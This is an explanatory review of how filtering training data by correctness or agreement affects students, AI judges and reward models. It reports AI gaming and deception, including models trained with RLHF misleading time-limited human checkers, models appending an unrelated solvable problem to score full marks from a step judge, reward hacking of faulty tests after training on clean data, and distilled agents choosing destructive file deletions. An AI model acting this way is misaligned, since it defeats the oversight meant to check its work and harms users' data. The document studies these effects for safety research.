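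Li and Cai prove that when a linear student learns from several teachers, giving more weight to teachers with smaller errors can make the student's avoidable error any number of times larger than it would be under the best weighting. This is because the student's error depends on which of the teachers' errors it absorbs.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A filter that leaves mostly easy questions does less harm if students can learn from them how to answer hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models often can. They gave models easy or hard examples with gold labels and tested them only on hard questions. For Llama 2 70B, the gain from easy examples was usually 70% to 100% of the gain from hard ones, both measured relative to the model without any examples.

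Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. They also used one based on how much probability weaker models gave the right answer, and report similar results with it. Using that measure is close to testing a student on what a weak teacher finds hard, though not specifically on the questions the teacher gets wrong.

The benefit of training on easy examples shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On college-level science and maths questions, training on 8th-grade examples gave 74% of the gain from training on college-level ones, and 3rd-grade examples gave 57%. Easy examples could be the better choice when hard ones were mislabelled more often. In one test, they were better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

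The models saw at most ten examples in a prompt, or 160 in most of the training experiments. That is too few to teach much science, so the examples probably brought out knowledge from pretraining, as Hase and colleagues suggest. Their result is weak evidence about hard questions that the student doesn't already know how to answer.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, chosen so that the probability of a right answer is σ(*θ* − *β*), where σ is the logistic function also used in reward models. They divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level with gold labels and tested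 it on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions, and helped less as the gap grew. Models trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on nearby difficulty levels but much worse from about the middle of the range upwards. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

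Kordi and colleagues think earlier researchers overestimated how well models generalize from easy to hard questions, partly because questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for models. In their data, school grade and question length had little to do with a question's difficulty for models. Their training also differed from the earlier work. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions, which left less ability for further training to elicit, and they updated all the weights over five passes through small training sets. Some of the losses may come from this training rather than the difficulty gap.

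Experiments with other training methods also disagree. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes five models, each trained with reinforcement learning on a single difficulty level. Those trained on the hardest levels had the best average scores on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level, while those trained on easy problems didn't improve at harder ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher guides it token by token. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones gave average scores within two points of each other. This method can use a problem even if the teacher seldom solves it, because the guidance doesn't depend on a correct final answer.

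Most of these datasets have no misleading pattern that fits the easy questions and fails on the hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompts and simple classifiers on datasets built to include such problems. All the methods did worse when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The teacher's opinion could be such a feature, because it always matches the truth in data filtered for correctness.

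## Training AI judges on cases the labeller can judge

A judge learns from verdicts, such as "this solution is wrong" or "response A is better". Developers can filter verdicts by correctness or agreement, as they do answers, but mistakes that get through the filter do more damage in a judge than in a model trained on answers.

### Who decides that a verdict is right

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge on its own verdicts without any human preference labels. In place of an answer key, they built pairs of responses in which one was meant to be worse:

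1. A model answers a user's request in the ordinary way.
2. The same model writes a similar but different request, and a good answer to it. That answer serves as the worse response to the original request.
3. The judge compares the two responses 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
4. The developers pick one verdict at random from those that chose the intended winner, and keep it with its reasoning. If there are none, they drop the pair.
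5. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and the new judge supplies the verdicts for the next round.

Apart from the constructed pairs, the method is the same as STaR. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with 87.0% for the same loop with human labels. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, the judge improved only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

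One possible reason is that the recipe produces only one kind of bad response, a good answer to the wrong question. A judge can learn to spot such answers without learning to spot a false step in an answer to the right question. All the training requests came from the reasoning category, yet accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose by only 2.5 points. It rose by 25 points on the hard chat questions, many of which also pair a good answer with an answer to a different request.

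The filter is also easy to pass, because a verdict has only two possible values. Even a judge that picks the intended winner only 10% of the time has a 79% chance of picking it at least once in 15 tries. The filter therefore removes mostly pairs that the judge gets wrong nearly every time, plus some in which the recipe failed and the "worse" response is better.

In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues ran a similar loop with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 response pairs. A verdict counted as right if it matched the dataset's label. GPT-4 produced those labels, so its accuracy as a judge limits their quality, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses.

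Training only on the matching verdicts changed the judge's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 67.75% to 67.4%. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when Mahan and colleagues also used the rejected verdicts, training the judge with DPO to prefer reasoning that led to the right verdict. That judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench, compared with 77.8% for the untrained model. Giving the judge the right verdict as a hint worked equally well on UltraFeedback, but the resulting judge did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

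*CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines rejection sampling with reinforcement learning, again rewarding verdicts that match a dataset's labels. All these methods filter for correctness, but "correct" only means that a verdict matches the label set by the recipe or the dataset's labeller.

Some tasks, such as judging stories, may have no label to match. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) has several leading models compare each pair of stories in both orders, and keeps only the pairs where every model picks the same story both times. It treats that choice as the ground truth, trains a judge to match it, and uses the judge to train a story-writing model. Swapping the order removes a model's preference for whichever story comes first, but any preference that all the models share remains and can pass to the judge and then to the story-writing model. *ConsistRM* (2026) relies on the consistency of the judge's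 own outputs, so it closely resembles majority-vote training.

### Preferences on which people agree

Developers also filter human preferences by agreement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers kept the three ratings closest together. If even those differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important.

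Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, because two of them noticed a serious error in the second response and three didn't. The rule keeps 1, 2 and 2 and discards the only two correct ratings, so the pair enters the dataset as a win for the faulty response. This kind of filtering can affect a lot of data. The developers of *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset with a similar rule, dropped about 10% of the samples for disagreement and excluded about half of all annotations over the whole process.

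Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether training on high-agreement comparisons produces better judges. They drew sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries from a larger collection and trained a reward model on each set. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on a random test set, ahead of the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was by far the worst. They argue that high-agreement pairs teach the model only superficial signs of quality, because people agree most when one summary is obviously worse.

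The high-agreement model was still better at judging factual consistency, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.35 for the mixed-agreement model. For relevance, its correlation was lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.74. The training sets were small and covered a single task, so these results are modest evidence about preference data in general.

Keeping pairs that annotators disagree about in the training data may not teach a judge to be unsure about them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score the two responses about as far apart when people disagree as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's label.

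### What V-STaR adds by keeping wrong solutions

Training a judge of mathematical solutions requires wrong solutions, which STaR throws away. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a verifier alongside the generator, the model that writes the solutions. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 16 solutions to every problem, and an answer key, or a set of tests for programs, was used to check them. The right solutions went into the generator's training data. The verifier trained with DPO on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. On a new problem, the generator writes many solutions and the verifier picks one.

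Using the verifier to choose among 64 solutions raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming compared with earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts, because some of those methods answered only once. But the verifier was also more accurate than a majority vote over the same number of solutions.

The original dataset's solutions also counted as right, so a problem the generator never solves can still provide training pairs, each made of a dataset solution and one of the generator's wrong answers. The verifier could learn to reject *x* < −3 for the earlier inequality even if the generator never wrote *x* > −3.

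### Wrong answers the labeller misses

V-STaR needs an answer key for every problem. If a person or a weaker model judges the solutions instead, a filter may drop the cases the labeller misjudges, which is different from dropping wrong solutions.

Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 solutions, half of them right, and its only mistakes are approving 20 of the wrong ones. A perfect correctness filter removes those 20 cases and keeps 980. The judge then trains on 480 wrong solutions, none of which contains an error the labeller missed. As with other students, the judge can't learn from the kept cases whether to predict the truth or the labeller's approval. If several labellers all approved the 20 wrong solutions, an agreement filter would keep them, marked as right.

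More wrong answers help only if they include new kinds of error. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to write faulty reasoning that deceives the judge, while training the judge to detect it. Models were on average 3.4 points more accurate with this judge than with the best earlier one, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar tasks. This training can expose errors that a judge misses, but something other than the judge must establish that the deceptive reasoning is wrong.

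The errors a judge must catch also change with the model it is judging. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges usually recognised right answers whichever model had written them, but caught far fewer wrong answers from stronger models. Weak models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A judge trained on a weak model's output may therefore train mostly on errors that a stronger model rarely makes.

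### Judges trained on easy problems

If people can label only easy problems, a judge trained on their labels is useful for hard problems only if it still judges those accurately. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained judges on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset and used them on levels 4 and 5. They weighted each solution's vote by the judge's score, which beat a plain majority vote by more on hard problems than on easy ones. With this method and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on MATH-500.

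Using the judge as a reward for training helped much less on hard problems. The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with the answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the judge and the easy answers | 45.4% | 14.9% |

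The test has 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, so the last two rows differ by only two hard problems. With other training data, the difference was again two problems. Sun and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of DPO in that setting. Accuracy on hard problems was 14.9% before any reinforcement learning. It rose to 16.0% when they used only easy problems, but fell to 10.7% when they added hard ones that only the judge could score.

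In programming, a judge trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of interview-level problems the model fully solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. The number of competition problems it fully solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

Later results are also mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) says that judges trained on simpler datasets struggle with questions from harder ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), rewards from a judge that did not use the answer key worked as well as rewards from the key on the full MATH training set, but the key worked better on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed.

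*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model trained with a judge's rewards, without reference answers, scored 43.4%, compared with 39.6% for one trained with a rule-based check against reference answers. The judge's advantage came partly from problems whose answers are difficult for a program to compare, which is a different difficulty from the labeller being unable to assess a solution.

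*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well frontier models could check their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That is a low baseline, because a model could match it by approving every step, without detecting any errors.

A student can also score well on familiar data but transfer poorly to other datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained strong reward models on a weak teacher's preferences and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Penalising the student for moving too far from its pretrained representations often helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points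 below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Why a blind spot costs more in a judge

In an ordinary student, a blind spot that covers 2% of questions causes errors on only that 2%. A judge with a blind spot of the same size can do far more harm, because anything that selects for high scores from the judge also selects for the errors it approves.

Suppose half of a model's candidate answers to a question are right, 48% are errors that the judge scores below every right answer, and 2% are errors that it scores above every right answer. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, this judge prefers the right one 96% of the time, which would look good on a benchmark. But when it chooses the best of *n* candidates, a single highly scored error is enough to beat all the right answers. The chance of choosing such an error is

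$$1 - 0.98^n$$

| Candidates | Highly scored error chosen | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 88% |
| 16 | 28% | 72% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 99% | 1% |

With only a few candidates to choose from, the judge helps because it removes ordinary errors. Beyond five candidates, adding more makes the chosen answers worse, and beyond 34 they are worse than answers chosen at random. Their scores keep rising, so a developer who watches only the scores won't notice the decline.

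Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the highly scored errors earn one point more than right answers and the penalty strength *β* is 0.25, the odds of such an error against a right answer rise from 1:25 to about 2:1, by the rule behind the sharpening formula for majority votes. Training can also teach the model to make the same kind of error on other questions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller ones. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose and then fell. Sun and colleagues found that choosing the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than a weighted vote, and suspected the same problem. A vote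 offers some protection because one highly scored error can't outweigh many right answers that agree.

The damage isn't always so severe. V-STaR's accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates and hadn't collapsed by 64. Its verifier had trained on the generator's mistakes, identified with an answer key, so it probably had fewer blind spots of this kind.

In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained against a judge that scored reasoning steps learned to attempt the given problem, fail, and then append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The judge gave the whole response full marks. Other versions of the reward led models to write more and more steps. These failures depended on how the developers used the judge, and one form of its reward worked better than an answer key. Requiring a fixed response format can block the appended problem, but it doesn't help with a wrong solution that looks normal.

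Human judges can have blind spots too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then asked people to check the models' answers in limited time. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems. The set of cases a labeller can judge may therefore shrink as the model trains, even if the labeller doesn't change. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues similarly consider automated feedback more open to shared errors and exploitation the less it rests on independent evidence.

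### Auditing the rejected cases

In the example of 1,000 marked solutions, the filter rejected every case that could have exposed the blind spot. Developers should therefore store the rejected cases and get gold labels for a random sample of them, from people with more time, better tools or more expertise than the original labeller. They can then measure how often the judge is wrong on cases it never trained on. Auditing the pairs that were dropped because annotators disagreed would also show how many were matters of taste and how many contained an error that some annotators missed. Developers can add corrected examples of each kind of error to the training data.

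If a judge makes no mistakes on a random sample of cases, the sample size gives an upper limit on its error rate. A judge that is wrong on a share *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of making no mistakes in *n* of them. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If the sample contains one mistake, a limit of 1% requires about 470 cases instead of 300.

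The limit applies only to the kind of case the developers sampled. An error rate of 1% may also still be too high for a judge that selects outputs. If 1% of a model's candidate answers were errors that the judge scored above every right answer, the judge would pick such an error from 64 candidates 47% of the time. Keeping that below 5% requires a rate under 0.08%, and establishing that rate would take a random sample of about 3,700 candidates with no such errors.

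Auditing the answers the judge selects takes much less work. Suppose such errors make up 0.1% of candidates. A random sample of 300 candidates would have a 74% chance of containing none of them, but if the judge chose each of the 300 answers from 64 candidates, about 19 would be such errors. The developers need to repeat this audit as the model trains, because its outputs change.

All these limits assume that the auditors recognise every error. Developers can test this by planting known errors in the sample. If the auditors catch only half of them, and the judge's real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, then finding no real errors in 300 cases implies an error rate below about 2%, not 1%.

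## What a check on the answer does not inspect

A filter that compares final answers with a key checks only the final answer, but the student trains on the whole response, including the reasoning and the teacher's wording. The student can therefore learn faults in the rest of the response even if every final answer is right. Some of these faults are selection effects, caused by which examples the filter keeps. Others are already in the teacher's outputs, and the filter doesn't remove them.

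### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book, and an hour ago she was on page 60. A model is asked how many more hours she needs to finish. It works out that 120 pages remain, but calculates that she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour. It then drops the minus sign and gives the correct answer, four hours.

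A solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps can even teach the student the teacher's systematic error. Suppose a teacher never reverses the inequality when dividing by a negative number, and it miscopies −2*x* < 6 as −2*x* > 6. Dividing by −2 without reversing the sign then gives *x* > −3, the right answer to the original question. The filter keeps the solution, and the student trains on an example in which the wrong rule appears to work.

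How often this happens depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share *s* of its attempts at a question, and its other attempts reach the right answer with probability *g*. The share of kept solutions with faulty reasoning is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

| Attempts with sound reasoning | Yes/no question | Five options | Number, lucky 1% of the time |
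|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 8% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 50% |

So the kept solutions to a hard question can be mostly lucky. A developer who finds a few of them may conclude that the training data cover that kind of question, even though hardly any of those solutions show how to answer it.

Right answers to harder problems are more likely to contain faulty reasoning. For *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read a 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level. About 8% of the right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 30% at the hardest level and about 30% among problems that the model solved only once in 256 attempts. Some self-training methods sample hard problems heavily, so they collect more faulty solutions along with the sound ones.

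The answer format also affects how many poor rationales pass the check. Zelikman and colleagues point out that guessing gets 20% of CommonsenseQA questions right and simple word associations about 30%. They expect yes/no tasks to produce many poor rationales. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel runs home. Their model's rationale restates the question, adds that squirrels are not small dogs, and ends with the correct answer, "tree". *Gazal-R1* (2025) cites a study in which accuracy on a multiple-choice US medical licensing exam fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when explanations were required.

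Stronger models also make these errors, but less often. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 14% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. The researchers had chosen questions on which a weaker model's right answers all came from faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower.

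### How much harm the faulty reasoning does

The filter can make a bad method look reliable. A model that "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. The filter keeps only the first solution, so the method never fails in the kept set. This selection effect is another reason to train on rejected answers as well, since they include the method's failures.

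Checking answers filters reasoning to some extent, because a method that seldom reaches the right answer supplies few of the solutions that are kept. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that a model had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the rationale from after training higher than the one from before.

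But the same researchers found clear harm when they made the sampling more random to collect more solutions. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. In arithmetic, the written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

The STaR paper also warns that the method strengthens any bias that helps predict the answers in the key. Hints may make this worse by drawing out biased answers the model wouldn't have given without them. The paper describes as encouraging that some rationales ignored gender where it was irrelevant. Asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the model wrote that people store sunglasses in purses. This is weak reassurance, because "woman" may still have influenced the choice of "purse". As the paper acknowledges, a model can choose an answer for a biased reason and then write an unbiased justification.

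Other experiments suggest that some faulty reasoning is worth accepting in exchange for more varied data. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared solutions from two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model could write three solutions with the computing the larger one needed for one. Among solutions that passed an answer check, the smaller model's had faulty reasoning more often than the larger model's, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. But they also covered more problems and included about twice as many distinct correct solutions per problem.

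Students trained on the smaller model's solutions did better on both datasets. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from them than from its own solutions. Filtered labels from a weak teacher worked well here, but this doesn't show that the faulty solutions were harmless. The weaker model's data also had greater coverage and variety, which may have outweighed some harm.

Checking answers can also matter less than expected. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning models. In the standard setup, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and averaged the Qwen model's scores on eight tests of maths, programming and science. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering the answers, including majority votes and checks by a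 language model, and none gave a significant improvement.

One likely reason is that a strong teacher makes few mistakes on most questions, so a filter has little to remove. A long solution with a wrong final answer may also contain mostly sound steps, which the filter discards. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that filtering by difficulty or length made a student worse, and attributes this to less varied answers. Those filters don't check correctness, but a correctness filter also reduces variety when it removes hard questions.

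These results don't rule out harm from faulty reasoning, because the tests mostly grade final answers or run programs. A student that learned a method that works only by luck would lose marks only on questions where the method gives a wrong answer. Random slips like Jo's negative pages probably matter little, since each is different. A wrong rule that recurs in many kept solutions has high error coherence, and the student is more likely to learn it.

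### Reward hacking learned from clean outputs

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model hacked more after training on data that contained no hacks.

GPT-4o-mini received simple programming problems with test cases, one of which had the wrong expected result. To pass every test, a program had to treat that case specially, which counted as a hack. For example, a function that returns the smallest of three numbers should return 0 for 10, 20 and 0, but the faulty test expected 20.

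The prompt used to generate the training data included an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks and removed any remaining hacks, partly by hand, which left 146 responses. They then trained the model on these responses with the instruction deleted from the prompt, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

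The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking went down, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The proposed explanation is that the reasoning still reflected the deleted instruction. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the smallest-number problem, it considered adding a special case to satisfy the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning makes the whole response more probable, including the part where the model thinks about hacking. Because the instruction that naturally led to these thoughts is missing from the training prompt, the model learns to bring them up unprompted, and it may act on them in a new problem.

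The contrast between the two runs, which differed in the training prompt, suggests that this isn't mainly a selection effect. The filtered responses lowered hacking when the original prompt was kept. One reader suggested that filtering had removed the problems where hacking comes naturally and left those where the model only talks about it. That could contribute, but the researchers had ten responses per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where hacking was common.

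They also trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before this training. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests that the readable content of the reasoning causes at least part of the effect, since a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini would be less likely to affect other models.

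*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that training on the 146 clean responses produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The similarity is less striking because the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack in the prompt, so the model could learn to limit its hacking to prompts with that instruction. The experiment covers one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help test the explanation.

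The researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But STaR's hinted rationales raise a similar concern, because their reasoning depended on a hint and the student learns to produce it without one.

### Subliminal learning

In the hacking experiment, a careful reader could have found the suspicious thoughts. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model told to love cats continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed everything except numbers and separators. After training on the filtered lists, a second model that had not been told to love cats became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

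Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, write reasoning for maths problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers, and the student still became somewhat misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that a misaligned teacher passed on some of its misalignment through MATH problems. It also found that substantial misalignment could transfer even when an aligned model had written the responses, as long as the teacher guiding the training was misaligned.

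The teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers it writes, and the filter checks only that they are numbers, so the effect in the number lists isn't a selection effect in the sense used here. One proposed explanation is that a model can't make some tokens more likely without also affecting unrelated ones. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers may then also become more likely to write "cat". This would help explain why the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model, since both then have the same side effects.

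Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the effect depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1.

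The prompt also mattered. In one run, a student trained on data from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply there.

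More data can make the trait stronger and more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 animal preferences in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose the most in only two cases, and a tiger-loving teacher might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, preference for the teacher's favorite rose the most in 14 cases. A harmless result on a small pilot dataset may therefore not hold for the full one.

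Dong and colleagues also found transfer between different model families, though it was noisier. And students trained only on numbers from a teacher trained on GSM8K problems got better at GSM8K and MATH. If a skill can pass through numbers, perhaps a blind spot can too, but that is a guess.

### Agents and what the filter leaves behind

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents, which are models that act by using tools. They trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file when archiving it would be enough. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. They then filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or included any of a long list of related words.

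The student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from the short plans in the data, which taught the student to act without investigating first. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first on 6.9%. When agents could investigate before acting, 24.9% of the students' first choices were destructive, compared with 4.9% for the control.

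This case may include a selection effect. Over three runs, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans from the destructive teacher, but at least 397 from the control teachers. The destructive teacher's students chose destruction first 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time, respectively, so the run that lost the most data had the strongest transfer. The filter also removed every plan for some tasks, and the pattern of what survived could carry information about the teacher that inspecting individual plans would not reveal.

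A simpler explanation, however, is that a teacher with a stronger tendency to delete writes more plans that the filter rejects and may also pass on more of that tendency by other routes. Across ten sets of runs, the link between heavy filtering and strong transfer was suggestive but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.109). With larger models, the trait still transferred even though the filter kept most of the data, so transfer doesn't require heavy filtering. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carries the trait.

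These experiments also used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply here, although Dang and colleagues did find transfer in Llama 3.1. Results varied greatly between runs. A second filter used a language model to check the plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200 plans and didn't reduce the transfer.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have exposed the problem. The student scored about as well as the untrained model on general knowledge, science and maths, and it mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things. The difference appeared on tasks where deletion was possible but nobody had asked for it, so Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks like these.
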